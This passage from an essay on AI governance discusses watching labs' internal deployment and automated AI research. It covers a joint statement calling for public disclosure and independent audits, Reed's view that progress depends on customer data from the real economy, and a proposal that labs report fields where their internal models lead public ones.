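People can support this kind of scrutiny without expecting an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one will happen, but in a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, they and the *AI 2027* team warned that a secret one would be dangerous and asked governments to watch for it. They reasoned that secrecy would hinder oversight and coordination, which may be necessary however transformative AI turns out to be.

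The statement's signatories want information about the latest capabilities, safety incidents, test results and methods of control to reach the public quickly, whereas most of the disclosures the laws require about internal use go to regulators in confidence. They also want independent auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end, and governments to hire people who can follow the technology. The two sides said they were working together on measurements that would show early on which of their two forecasts was coming true. The share of research done by AI would be an obvious candidate, provided someone also measured whether better models were arriving sooner.

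Reed thinks that the growing attention to internal deployment and automated AI research "may well be misplaced". If models can become good at most work only by doing it in the real economy, the next stage of progress will look like a long effort to win customers and collect their data. Regulators would then learn more from the agreements labs make to obtain companies' records, and from which industries the labs try to enter themselves, than from watching data centres. Reed also wants governments to think about what the owners of such data should ask for in return, especially in Europe, which has little chance of building a superintelligence but has a lot of scientific and industrial data.

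Reed's argument is a reasonable warning against watching only the labs, but a weaker case for ignoring internal use. It largely doesn't apply to programming, so it gives little reason to expect that a model would have to leave the lab before becoming dangerous at hacking.

Disclosure could also help test Reed's view. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report the fields in which their internal models are far ahead of public ones. If the gap kept growing in programming and mathematics but stayed small in negotiation and management, Reed would probably be right about what labs need from the economy. If the gap grew in all four fields while a lab was getting little new data from its customers, the case for watching the data centre would be much stronger.
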